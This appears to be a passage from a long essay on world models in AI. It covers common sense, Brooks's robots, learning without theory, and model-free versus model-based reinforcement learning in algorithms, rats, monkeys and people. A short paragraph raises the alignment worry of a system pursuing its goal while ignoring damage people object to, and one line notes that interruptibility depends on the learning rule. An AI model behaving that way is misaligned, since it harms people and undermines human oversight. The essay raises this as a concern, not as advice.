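Suppose a customer asks a courier to leave a parcel somewhere safe. A programmer who wants a machine to follow this request might start with the rule that a safe place is dry and out of sight of the street. A recycling bin meets both conditions, so the programmer adds a rule excluding bins. But if the customer keeps a spare, clean bin for parcels, that rule needs an exception. Every rule holds only in some circumstances, and recognising those circumstances takes common sense.

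AI researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1970s and named it the commonsense knowledge problem. Around 1970, researchers at MIT wrote programs for "microworlds", small artificial domains that they hoped to enlarge and join together. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for instance, carried out English commands about toy blocks. Minsky then proposed "frames", data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party, with slots that hold the usual details until more specific information replaces them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus judged that none of this came close to everyday understanding. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching the philosopher Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

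Heidegger was a reasonable choice because his teacher, Edmund Husserl, had spent twenty-five years trying to spell out what a mind must contain to represent everyday objects, and had come up with something very like Minsky's frames. Husserl kept finding that he had to include more of the person's understanding of everything else, and at seventy-five he called the work an "infinite task". Heidegger concluded that the project rested on a mistake, because someone who hammers in a nail is exercising a skill in a setting of tools, purposes and social roles, and need not represent any of this as a set of facts.

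Dreyfus and Dreyfus apply the same idea to what a child knows about liquids and solids. Researchers who tried to write this knowledge down produced either rules that needed yet more common sense to apply, or formulas too complicated to be in any child's head. Perhaps a child who plays with water and sand for several years just learns to recognise typical cases and respond to them in typical ways. The full argument runs as follows:

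1. A symbolic program needs everyday understanding in the form of facts and rules that hold in any context.
2. People can tell which facts matter only in a context and for some purpose.
3. They do this by know-how, a skill at recognising whole situations and responding to them.
4. Nobody can spell out a skill of this kind in context-free elements and rules.

Symbolic programs will therefore miss everyday understanding, while a network that learns to recognise patterns might acquire it.

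Symbolic researchers replied that the problem must be solvable, because people have solved it. This assumes that people hold the knowledge as facts, which the Dreyfus brothers doubted. But the brothers' evidence for know-how was largely that other people had failed to write the facts down, and thirty years of failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. They said only that common sense "might well be everyday know-how". Language models have since strengthened their case. They learned from examples to answer ordinary questions about wet parcels and spilt milk, without the catalogue of a few hundred thousand facts that Minsky had hoped would be enough. However, the examples were texts in which people had already stated a great many facts.

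The brothers also draw a stronger conclusion, that people may behave intelligently without having any theory of the world, but this doesn't follow from the argument. The courier with twenty years' experience can't write down most of what she knows, yet she may still have a map of the city in her head. A network could likewise learn a world model that no engineer could have written.

They offer a separate reason to doubt that networks contain anything like a theory. If a trained network learns one more association, some of its hidden units may change what they respond to, so those units cannot have been tracking permanent features of the domain. They also cite a network that Hinton trained on family relationships, in which a few units roughly matched generation or nationality and most matched nothing that people have a word for. These were reasonable observations about the small networks of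 the 1980s, but whether they hold for large language models is disputed. The argument would be weaker if Cammarata is right that most neurons in such a model have one main function, but that estimate is a working hypothesis with prominent critics.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, attacked the explicit world model on more practical grounds. Robots of the time used most of their computing power to merge sensor readings into one consistent map. If a camera indicated that an object was approaching and a sonar indicated the opposite, the program had to resolve the conflict before the robot could act. Brooks instead built a system without a central map, in which layers of simple modules ran at the same time, each with its own route from sensing to action.

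One early robot had three layers. The lowest kept it from hitting things. It treated each sonar reading as a push away from the object, stronger the nearer the object was, and moved the robot in the direction of the pushes' sum. The next layer made the robot wander by choosing a random heading every ten seconds or so. It combined that heading with the pushes from the sonars and sent the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's command. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, replacing the random heading with its own. Brooks called this arrangement the subsumption architecture. His team got each layer working on a real robot before adding the next, and if a higher layer sent no commands, the lower ones carried on.

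A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its fingers closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between them. No part of the robot signalled to the arm that it had found a can. If someone took the can away at the last moment, Herbert had no stored record of a can to correct. Brooks described this as using the world as its own model.

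He connected the engineering to a claim about intelligence in general:

1. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and react well to their surroundings, and very little time after that to add language and reasoning.
2. Perceiving and acting are therefore probably the hard part of intelligence.
3. Robots can perceive and act in ordinary offices without a central model of the world.

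On this view, researchers should start with simple but complete robots and add to them, leaving out the central model.

The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of its difficulty, since evolution was not directed towards language, and reasoning may have evolved quickly only because so much was already in place. The robots are better evidence, because they showed that a machine can do useful things in a changing environment with much less internal description than most researchers had thought necessary. But they had only a few simple jobs, and a more recent theorem limits how far an agent with many different goals could go with so little internal description.

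Brooks is an awkward ally for connectionists. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes his approach as having more in common with biological systems than with most AI. But his team designed the modules and wired them together by hand, and he denied that the result was connectionism. He argued for leaving the world unmodelled but said much less in favour of learning.

Brooks also had to correct critics who took his most famous title to mean that he wanted no representation at all, a criticism he called "invalid". He rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional kind of representation, in which every object in the world has its own symbol, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". His student Maja Matarić built a robot in this style that stored a map, in the ordinary sense, of the landmarks it passed and could find its way back to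 them.

Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, in which a program can act and observe the results, and experiments there cost far less. Many of today's AI agents work entirely in software. Etzioni's objection doesn't affect Brooks's point about central models, because a program in a database can also check its surroundings instead of relying on a stored description of them.

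### Anderson's holism

Brooks complained that AI researchers did the difficult part of a problem themselves before their programs started. A program could work out how to reach a banana because a person had already described a chair only as something one can sit and stand on, leaving out its colour, weight and wobbly leg. Monica Anderson bases her whole position on a similar complaint. Weird Things' *the amazing intuitive, understanding a.i.?* (2012) quotes a passage that defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems in their contexts. Programmers are trained to strip away the context and divide what remains into small reusable pieces, so Anderson thought they were the wrong people to work on AI.

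Anderson calls deciding what to leave out "Epistemic Reduction", and the aim is for machines to learn to do it themselves. *Experimental Epistemology* gives as a reason that science has no equations for it, so people have to rely on experience. A further premise, implied more than stated, is that a machine depending on a person for this step has not taken over the part that needs intelligence.

A very simple network can learn to discount some irrelevant features without being told which ones they are. For example, a perceptron learning to tell horses from goats might have one input for "has hooves" and another for "has a mane". "Has hooves" is active for both animals, so each missed horse raises its weight and each goat mistaken for a horse lowers it. "Has a mane" is active only for horses, so its weight only rises. After enough mistakes, the mane counts for much more than the hooves.

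An essay in Anderson's vocabulary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted without naming its author, describes the answers of model-free systems as "guesses", though with enough learning they can be highly reliable. The essay accepts this fallibility because the people who build the systems no longer have to understand the problem. *Experimental Epistemology* likewise includes the maxim "All intelligences are fallible".

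Weird Things replies that all this is ordinary computer science, because context determines what a program should do next and programmers can't ignore it. It also calls neural networks a triumph of the reductionism that Anderson attacks, since researchers simplified the brain's cells as far as they could and studied what many of them do together. The blog is right about how engineers build networks, and the horse-and-goat example is only arithmetic. But Rosenblatt also recommended building them this way. One can describe every unit exactly and still have no description of the horse, so the reply answers Anderson's objection to reductionism but doesn't settle who should do the simplifying.

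A more damaging criticism concerns the word "understanding", which Anderson relies on heavily. Critics have compared it to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Saying that a system succeeds because it understands may simply rename the success. *Experimental Epistemology* partly answers this by requiring theories of understanding to be detailed enough for someone to program them and measure the effect. Its examples don't meet this requirement. "You cannot Reason about that which you do not Understand" may well be true, but two engineers who agreed on it could build completely different systems.

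Anderson's most striking claims are that alignment is trivial and that malevolent behaviour has to be programmed in. The summary of the July 2023 interview by Provoke.fm gives no reasons for either. The claim about malevolence also fits badly with the rest of the position, because if a system learns its behaviour from data instead of being programmed, a harmful habit could arise in the same way as a useful one. Most people who worry about alignment are concerned about indifference rather than malevolence. They fear a system that pursues some goal competently and ignores the damage, perhaps while fully understanding that people would object. Tests of trained models can help settle who is right.

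### Whether learning can do without theory

Some enthusiasts have gone further and proposed that machine learning could free science from theory altogether. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that this is impossible. One target is Chris Anderson of *Wired* magazine, who is no relation to Monica Anderson's project but made a similar-sounding claim about big data in 2008. The core of the argument is short:

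1. Machine learning is induction, because it draws general conclusions from a limited number of examples.
2. Induction always needs some assumption that is not in the examples.
3. Any such assumption about the subject is theory, in a broad sense that includes concepts and background knowledge.

No machine learning is therefore free of theory.

The second step goes back to David Hume, and computer scientists have proved a version of it in the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose the courier sorts places by four yes-or-no features, such as whether there is running water or a smell of bread, which gives 16 kinds of place. She knows for 12 of them whether a parcel would be safe there, and has to guess the other four. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways in which those four could turn out. Each of the four is safe in eight of the 16 ways and unsafe in the other eight, so any guess about it is right in half of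 them. If all 16 ways are equally likely, guessing from similar places is no better than tossing a coin or guessing the exact opposite. Learning works because the possibilities are not equally likely in the real world, and a learner that relies on similarity assumes that they are not.

According to Andrews, people bring in theory when they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Andrews's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Biologists knew that if two distant parts of a protein tend to vary together across related sequences, they probably touch when the protein folds. The engineers built a large database of sequences so that the network could use this clue, and also gave it the known structures of similar proteins. Using neuroscience as their example, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues similarly find in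 *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?* that human designers and modellers keep an essential role.

This rules out learning with no assumptions, but Rosenblatt never proposed that, and "similar places are usually alike" is a far weaker assumption than a street map. Srećković, Berber and Filipović, whom Andrews criticises, call machine learning "theory-agnostic" in the narrower sense that people make no prior assumptions about the mechanism behind the data. That overstates the case for AlphaFold, whose designers knew a good deal about proteins but still left the network to learn how the clues determine a shape. The success of networks suggests that people often have to put in much less by hand than symbolic researchers believed. Andrews would resist even this claim, on the grounds that nobody can measure theory by the amount.

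Monica Anderson's methods are harder to defend here than Rosenblatt's. A person who chooses the training examples has already discarded most of the world as irrelevant, so the machine does only part of the reduction.

### What it costs to leave behaviour unspecified

An inspector verifies a lift by checking that, for every combination of buttons and floors, it does something the specification permits. Rosenblatt's method deliberately omits such a specification. A trainer supplies the right answer for some examples, and for all other inputs the network's output is whatever its weights happen to produce. The inspector can try more examples and count the mistakes, but only if someone can recognise a mistake.

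Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw that this is not always possible. A network should treat new cases as it treats old ones of the same type, but they ask what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer can call this a failure to generalise, but could equally well conclude that the network had been using a different definition of the type all along. The training examples fit both definitions, so they can't show which one is correct.

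Designers can reduce the danger by building the network so that it can learn only certain kinds of generalisation. The brothers objected that the common sense would then come from the designer, and would be missing in any situation the designer had not foreseen. They suspected that a network would share people's sense of what is reasonable only if it had something like a human body, with human needs and emotions. Language models, which have no bodies, have picked up much more of that sense than the brothers expected. But a model that usually agrees with people can still have a different definition of what is reasonable, and ordinary cases won't reveal the difference.

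This drawback is partly avoidable. An inspector can test for a short rule such as "Never ride on to a closed bridge" without a complete account of good riding. But people most want machines to follow instructions like "Leave the parcel somewhere safe", and an inspector who tried to write a test for that would face the same endless list of exceptions as the programmer.

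## Learning by trial and error without a model, in machines and in animals

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for how things turned out. A trainer who can't define a safe place for a parcel can often still score a delivery afterwards. The model-free methods of reinforcement learning are also the closest engineers have come to a precise account of habit, so they can help test whether an imitation of the brain could do without a world model.

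### Temporal-difference learning

The main difficulty is delay. The courier gets her tip when she hands over the parcel, several turns after the fountain, and she has to work out which turns deserve the credit. She could wait until the end of the round and then credit every junction with what followed. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, doesn't wait. The agent revises its estimate for one place as soon as it reaches the next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that its estimate for the new place stands in for all the reward still to come:

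*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state the agent has just left and *s*′ is the state it has reached. *V*(*s*) is its estimate of the total reward it will collect from *s* onwards, and *r* is the reward it received on the way to *s*′. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves, and the arrow means "replace with". The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what *s* now appears to be worth and the agent's earlier estimate. *Learning to Play* classes the method as model-free because the formula contains no probabilities of moving from one state to another.

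Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B leads to a reward of 10, after which the round ends. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and both values start at 0. On the first pass, the agent moves from A to B and receives no reward. B's value is still 0, so A's value stays at 0. The agent then collects the reward, and B's value rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the second pass, A's value rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25, and B's rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5. Over many more passes, the values approach 9 for A and 10 for B.

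If the reward is removed before the third pass, the agent moves from A to B, whose value is still 7.5, and raises the value of A to 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5. The agent finds that B no longer yields a reward only after it has doubled the value of A.

A planner instead stores the facts that A leads to B and that B gives a reward of 10. It calculates the value of A when needed, and gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 after a single pass. Once it records that B gives no reward, the next value it calculates for A is 0.

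| After pass | Reward at B | Model-free value of A | Model-free value of B | Planner's value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.94 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.83 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0 |

A variation of the example will matter for the animal experiments. Suppose that after the second pass someone carries the agent straight to B several times, and it finds no reward there. B's value falls towards 0, but A's value stays at 2.25, because the agent revises it only when travelling from A.

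### Q-learning

Values of places are not enough to choose an action. An agent that knows the market is worth 8 and the canal is worth 3 still needs to know which turn leads to which, and that knowledge is a transition model. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins developed in the late 1980s, avoids this by scoring each action in each state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

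*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the score for taking action *a* in state *s*, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest score among the actions *a*′ available in the next state, *s*′. The agent usually picks the action with the highest score, but occasionally picks one at random in case a better action's score is too low.

Suppose the courier's score for turning left at the fountain is 4. She turns left, receives no reward yet, and reaches the market, where handing over the parcel scores 8 and browsing the stalls scores 2. With the same learning rate and discount as before, her score for turning left becomes 4 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 8 − 4) = 5.6. This holds even if she then browses, because the formula uses the best next action whether or not she takes it. A related method, SARSA, uses the action she actually takes, so browsing would lower the score to 2.9. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024)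 calls this distinction between performed and merely calculated actions a major subtlety of the field. The distinction also affects whether people can interrupt such an agent without changing what it learns.

### Data, computation and flexibility

The planner in the example learned as much from one pass as the model-free agent learned from many, because it could combine facts that it had picked up separately. But it has to calculate more each time it chooses a turn. At each junction, a Q-learner compares four scores. A planner that looks ten junctions ahead, with four turns at each, faces 4¹⁰ possible routes, or about a million. It can reuse calculations where routes pass through the same places, but it still has much more work to do than the Q-learner.

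A planner can also switch to a new goal without further experience if its model is right. But small errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. A Q-learner avoids this problem because it chooses actions without predicting a sequence of steps.

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore called the choice between learning with a model and learning without one a matter of some debate. The best-known systems since then include both kinds. DeepMind's Deep Q-Networks replaced the table of scores with a neural network, which took the screen of an Atari game as input and gave a score for each joystick action. In 2015 the same design learned 49 games, each from scratch, and reached at least three-quarters of a professional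 tester's score on more than half of them. It needed the equivalent of about 38 days of play for each game. The tester had practised for about two hours, but also had a lifetime of experience with objects that fall, bounce and block the way.

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learned a model of the game without being given the rules, and used it to search ahead. Its network learned to predict only what the search needed, such as the reward and value that would follow a series of moves, so it didn't have to predict the screen itself. It matched AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) describes MuZero as using temporal-difference methods "without requiring a model of the environment". This is right only in Monica Anderson's sense, that people don't have to supply the model.

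Agents that learn a model seemed at first to need much less data than model-free agents. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, beat the human tester on a typical Atari game after two hours of play. Two years later a model-free agent called BBF did about as well with the same amount of play. However, BBF was also trained to predict its own later internal activity, which is a modest kind of transition model, so it isn't purely model-free.

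Model-free methods now also help to train language models. After a network has learned to predict text, developers adjust it with rewards for good answers. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, name Proximal Policy Optimization as the most common algorithm for this. It makes well-rewarded outputs more likely without building a separate model of what they lead to. But the network has already learned a great deal from text by then, so the method's success is weak evidence of what trial and error could achieve alone. Researchers have also found planning inside an agent trained with a model-free algorithm, so using such an algorithm does not guarantee a model-free result.

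### Rats that learned without reward

Psychologists argued about the same two kinds of learning long before anyone programmed them. In the first half of the twentieth century, most held that learning strengthens links between stimuli and movements. Their favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing responses (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Edward Tolman thought that rats instead learned something like a map.

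Tolman and Charles Honzik published a test of this in 1930. Once a day, they ran three groups of rats through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third first found food on the eleventh day. Until then the third group improved very little, but the next day they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food.

A temporal-difference learner could not have done this. Without reward, every *r* and every *V* is 0, so the error is always 0 and nothing changes. On the eleventh day, it would have had to learn the maze from scratch.

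Tolman's more famous experiment, published in 1946, is weaker evidence. Rats learned to reach food by crossing a round table and following an alley with several turns. The experimenters then blocked the alley and offered 18 paths that fanned out from the table. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats with only learned responses should have taken path 9 or 10, the most similar to the old one. About a third took path 6, the most popular choice, which pointed towards the food. But a lamp had shone near the food during training, so the rats may have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, criticises textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, and notes that some researchers have abandoned the idea that mammals form such maps.

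Tolman also noticed that rats often paused at a junction and looked back and forth. Later researchers found that hippocampal neurons that normally respond to particular places become active at such junctions, in a pattern consistent with the rat exploring possible routes in its head. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats that paused and looked more were better learners, and they did it less as they got used to the maze. The courier might similarly have consulted a mental map in her first year and ridden by habit in her twentieth.

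### Devalued rewards

A rat's behaviour in a maze can have other explanations, such as a lamp that guides it, so later experimenters used levers. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free. They then let each rat eat one kind and injected it with lithium chloride, which made it ill and put it off that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no pellets. The rats pressed less if they had been put off the pellets they had worked for than if they had been put off the free ones.

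This experiment corresponds to the case in which someone carries the agent straight to B. The rats had never received a disgusting pellet after pressing the lever, so no error signal could have lowered the value of pressing. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now bad.

Adams found in 1982 that rats trained for 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the pellets lost their appeal, while rats trained for 500 carried on as before. With longer training, pressing had become a habit in the strict sense, with a stored value that no longer depended on the outcome.

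In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats treated with lithium chloride ate far fewer of the pellets, but in a test without pellets they pressed the lever as often as untreated rats. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the untreated rats. They already disliked the pellets during the first test, but the dislike affected their pressing only after direct experience, as expected of a model-free learner.

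The two ways of choosing depend on partly different brain circuits. Dolan and Dayan describe experiments on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral part stay sensitive to the value of the outcome even after long training, while damage to the dorsomedial part makes habits appear early. In people the evidence for habits is less consistent. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that heavily trained volunteers kept working for food they no longer wanted, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such habits.

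### Dopamine as an error signal

The most direct evidence for temporal-difference learning in the brain comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded in these ways.

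The temporal-difference error behaves the same way. Let A be the moment when the light comes on and B the moment just before the juice, with fully learned values of 9 and 10. Nothing predicts the light, so the value just before it is roughly 0, and the error when it appears is 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1. Between A and B the error is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. After B, the error is 10 − 10 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 − 10 = −10 if it doesn't.

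Later work tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe an experiment in which researchers artificially activated the dopamine neurons at this stage, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

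This match between an algorithm and a brain is remarkable, but it doesn't show that the brain is model-free. A planner can also learn from surprises, and the monkeys' task was so simple that both kinds of learner would have made the same predictions. Dudhabhate and Costa report that devaluing a reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, whereas a signal based only on stored values should have taken several more trials to fall.

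### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed to separate model-based from model-free learning in people. On each of 201 trials, 17 volunteers chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two coloured screens 70% of the time and to the other 30%. On that screen they made another choice, which might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

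In this example, symbol 1 leads to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time, and symbol 2 does the reverse. A volunteer picks symbol 1, lands on Y, and wins. A model-free learner raises its score for symbol 1, because choosing it ended in a win. A planner raises its estimate of Y's value and switches to symbol 2, which leads there more often. If both screens were worth 0.5 before the win and Y is now worth 0.6, symbol 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and symbol 2 is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

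The volunteers used both methods. Wins made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether they had taken the common or the rare route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

Daw and colleagues also scanned the volunteers' brains during the task. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, to follow only the model-free error. It followed a blend of the model-free and model-based errors, and the signal was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. This is evidence against the view that a habit learner and a planner work separately and compete for control.

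Other researchers doubt that the task measures what it is supposed to. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that some model-free strategies can look like planning under certain conditions. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, suspected that volunteers who seemed model-free were planning with a mistaken idea of the task. They gave 21 people a version about magic carpets and 24 people a version about spaceships, with a story that explained the rare routes. In a later account of the project, they wrote that the new instructions removed all evidence of model-free learning. Their 2020 paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concludes that people who understand the task show little or no simple model-free influence.

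Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022), by contrast, explained almost nothing to their 67 healthy volunteers, who had to learn from experience how a simplified version of the task worked. In the first session of 300 trials, the group's choices looked model-free, and by the third session only 10 of the 67 were using a model. After the researchers explained the structure, model-based choice rose sharply. Similarly, in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, only 9 of 21 people leaned towards model-based choices when nobody had told them which feature of the symbols mattered.

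To test whether the uninstructed volunteers were also planning with mistaken models, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three kinds of mistaken planner to their data. All three fitted worse than the ordinary mixture. But the volunteers had learned more than their choices showed. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key about 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one, so their brains were already predicting what came next, although they weren't yet using the prediction to choose. The two sets of results fit together if people often repeat rewarded actions while they don't understand a task, and plan once someone has explained how it works.

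### A method between habit and planning

Some of the apparent planning may come from a cheaper method, which stores where each state tends to lead but keeps rewards separate. This store is called the successor representation. For each pair of states, it holds *M*(*s*, *s*′), the discounted number of future visits to *s*′ that the agent expects when it starts from *s*. The value of a state is then:

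*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′)*R*(*s*′)

*R*(*s*′) is the reward at *s*′, and the sum runs over all states. In the earlier example, *M*(A, B) is 0.9, because the agent always reaches B one step after A. With a reward of 10 at B, the value of A is 9. If the agent learns that the reward is gone, the value of A drops to 0 at once, without the agent having to search through possible routes.

An agent that stores predictions of which places it will visit would still fail at first if a bridge closed, because those predictions assume the old route and it has to relearn them by travelling. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that the dorsomedial striatum could hold values computed from such predictions, while the dorsolateral striatum holds ordinary stored values. That would explain the effects of damage to each part. It would also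 mean that a rat can pass the devaluation test without a full world model, so the test is better evidence against pure habit than for planning.

### Dopamine research since 2025

Recent experiments have complicated the link between dopamine and model-free learning. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats given pairs of neutral cues without reward. Cue A always came before B, and C before D. Over the sessions, the dopamine response to B and D, which the rats could predict, fell faster than the response to A and C. When the researchers reversed the order in a separate group, so that B and D came without warning, the response to them returned immediately.

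The temporal-difference error for reward should be 0 throughout, as it would have been for Tolman's unfed rats. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine also signals errors in predicting what will happen next, which an animal needs to learn a transition model. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, had already found that raising people's dopamine levels made their choices in a two-step task more model-based.

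Other results point towards a kind of learning even simpler than the temporal-difference rule. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse made a movement that the sound did not yet predict, and rose less as the choice became routine. The size of the reward made no significant difference to this signal. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release there, the mice became more likely to repeat that response to the same sound. The signal strengthens whatever the animal usually does, with no estimate of whether that brings a reward. It cannot find good actions by itself, so the brain would need the reward signal to discover a useful response and could then use the signal in the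 tail to make that response habitual.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, challenge the learning rule itself. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and another waited 600. The first group needed an average of 94 pairings to learn that the tone meant sugar, while the second needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn, even though the first had about ten times as many trials in that time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group.

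Temporal-difference learning can reproduce this if the learning rate, α, is set ten times higher for the group that waited longer, since the theory does not fix the value of α. But the theory does not explain why α should rise in proportion to the wait. Burke and colleagues prefer an account in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it, with more learning after a longer gap.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* still treats the classic temporal-difference error as the best description of brief dopamine bursts. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* proposes a variant in which dopamine in one region reflects an error based on only part of the available information and trains one pathway of a larger network. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either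 substantially improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. Researchers agree that many dopamine neurons respond to surprising rewards, but disagree about how much else these neurons respond to.

### Predictive coding

The theory of predictive coding goes much further and holds that the brain's main function is to maintain an internal model of the world. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed an influential version for the visual cortex in 1999. In their version, higher areas send predictions of activity down to lower areas, and the lower areas send back the errors.

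A toy version has one higher unit with activity *h*, connected to one lower unit by a weight *w*. The prediction is *w* × *h*. If *w* is 2 and *h* is 1, the prediction is 2. Suppose the lower unit's actual activity is 3, so the error is 1. The network uses this error twice:

change in *h* = *k*₁ × *w* × error

change in *w* = *k*₂ × *h* × error

With *k*₁ at 0.1, *h* rises by 0.2, the prediction becomes 2.4 and the error shrinks to 0.6. This happens within moments and corresponds to perception, as the network revises its estimate of what is out there. The rate *k*₂ is much smaller, perhaps 0.001, so the weight hardly changes on any one occasion. Over many occasions, these small changes accumulate, and the weights store what the network has learned about the world. Like backpropagation, the method learns from errors, but it adjusts each connection using only information available at that connection's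 two ends.

Rao and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for the theory. Nearly every connection from one area of the cortex to another is matched by a connection in the opposite direction, as the theory requires. Researchers have found neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that respond to predictions or to errors. In monkeys, images that caused a strong early response in higher face-selective areas caused reduced activity in lower areas shortly afterwards, as if a successful prediction had cancelled the input.

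These findings support the idea that the brain predicts its own input, but a transition model must predict the next state, and the toy network, like a Hopfield network, deals only with the present one. Rao and colleagues propose "active predictive coding", in which each area of the cortex learns two functions. One predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and the other chooses the action. They point out that activity across almost the whole mouse cortex, including traditionally sensory areas, reflects a coming movement. This shows that information about actions reaches the areas that would need it to predict consequences, but not that they use it to do so.

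### What this means for copying the brain

Anyone who wants to copy the brain without using world models has to leave out parts of the brain. Tolman and Honzik's rats learned the layout of a maze without reward, and Adams and Dickinson's rats worked out the consequences of a change they had never experienced at the lever. An agent with only stored values could do neither. It would act like a rat after 500 lever presses, responding quickly and reliably only while conditions stay the same.

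The animal evidence is easier to reconcile with Monica Anderson's position, which allows learned models, because nobody gave the rats a plan of the maze. People, though, seem to learn less well from experience alone. Most of the uninstructed volunteers were still not planning after 900 trials in a world with a handful of states, and a short explanation helped them more than all that practice. Much of what people know about how the world works may come from being told, which is an argument for giving machines descriptions as well as experience.

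Those who want an explicit world model can't simply appeal to the brain either. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found model-based and model-free values in the same region, and no one can inspect a rat's mental map and correct an error in it. Rao and colleagues recommend giving language models a dedicated world model and separate networks to choose actions, a design they present as inspired by the brain. But in their own theory, each area of the cortex both models the world and chooses actions. Separate networks may make a machine easier to inspect, which would be a good reason to use them even if no brain does.

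## The case that trust requires an explicit world model

An experienced courier radios in the route she plans to take. Her dispatcher traces it on a map, sees that it crosses the closed bridge, and sends her another way. He doesn't need to know whether she picked the route by habit or by planning. Researchers who want AI systems to come with explicit world models want to be in the dispatcher's position, and their reasons have little to do with brains. They share an argument that runs roughly like this:

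1. To rely on a system in situations that nobody has tested, people need to know what its actions will probably cause.
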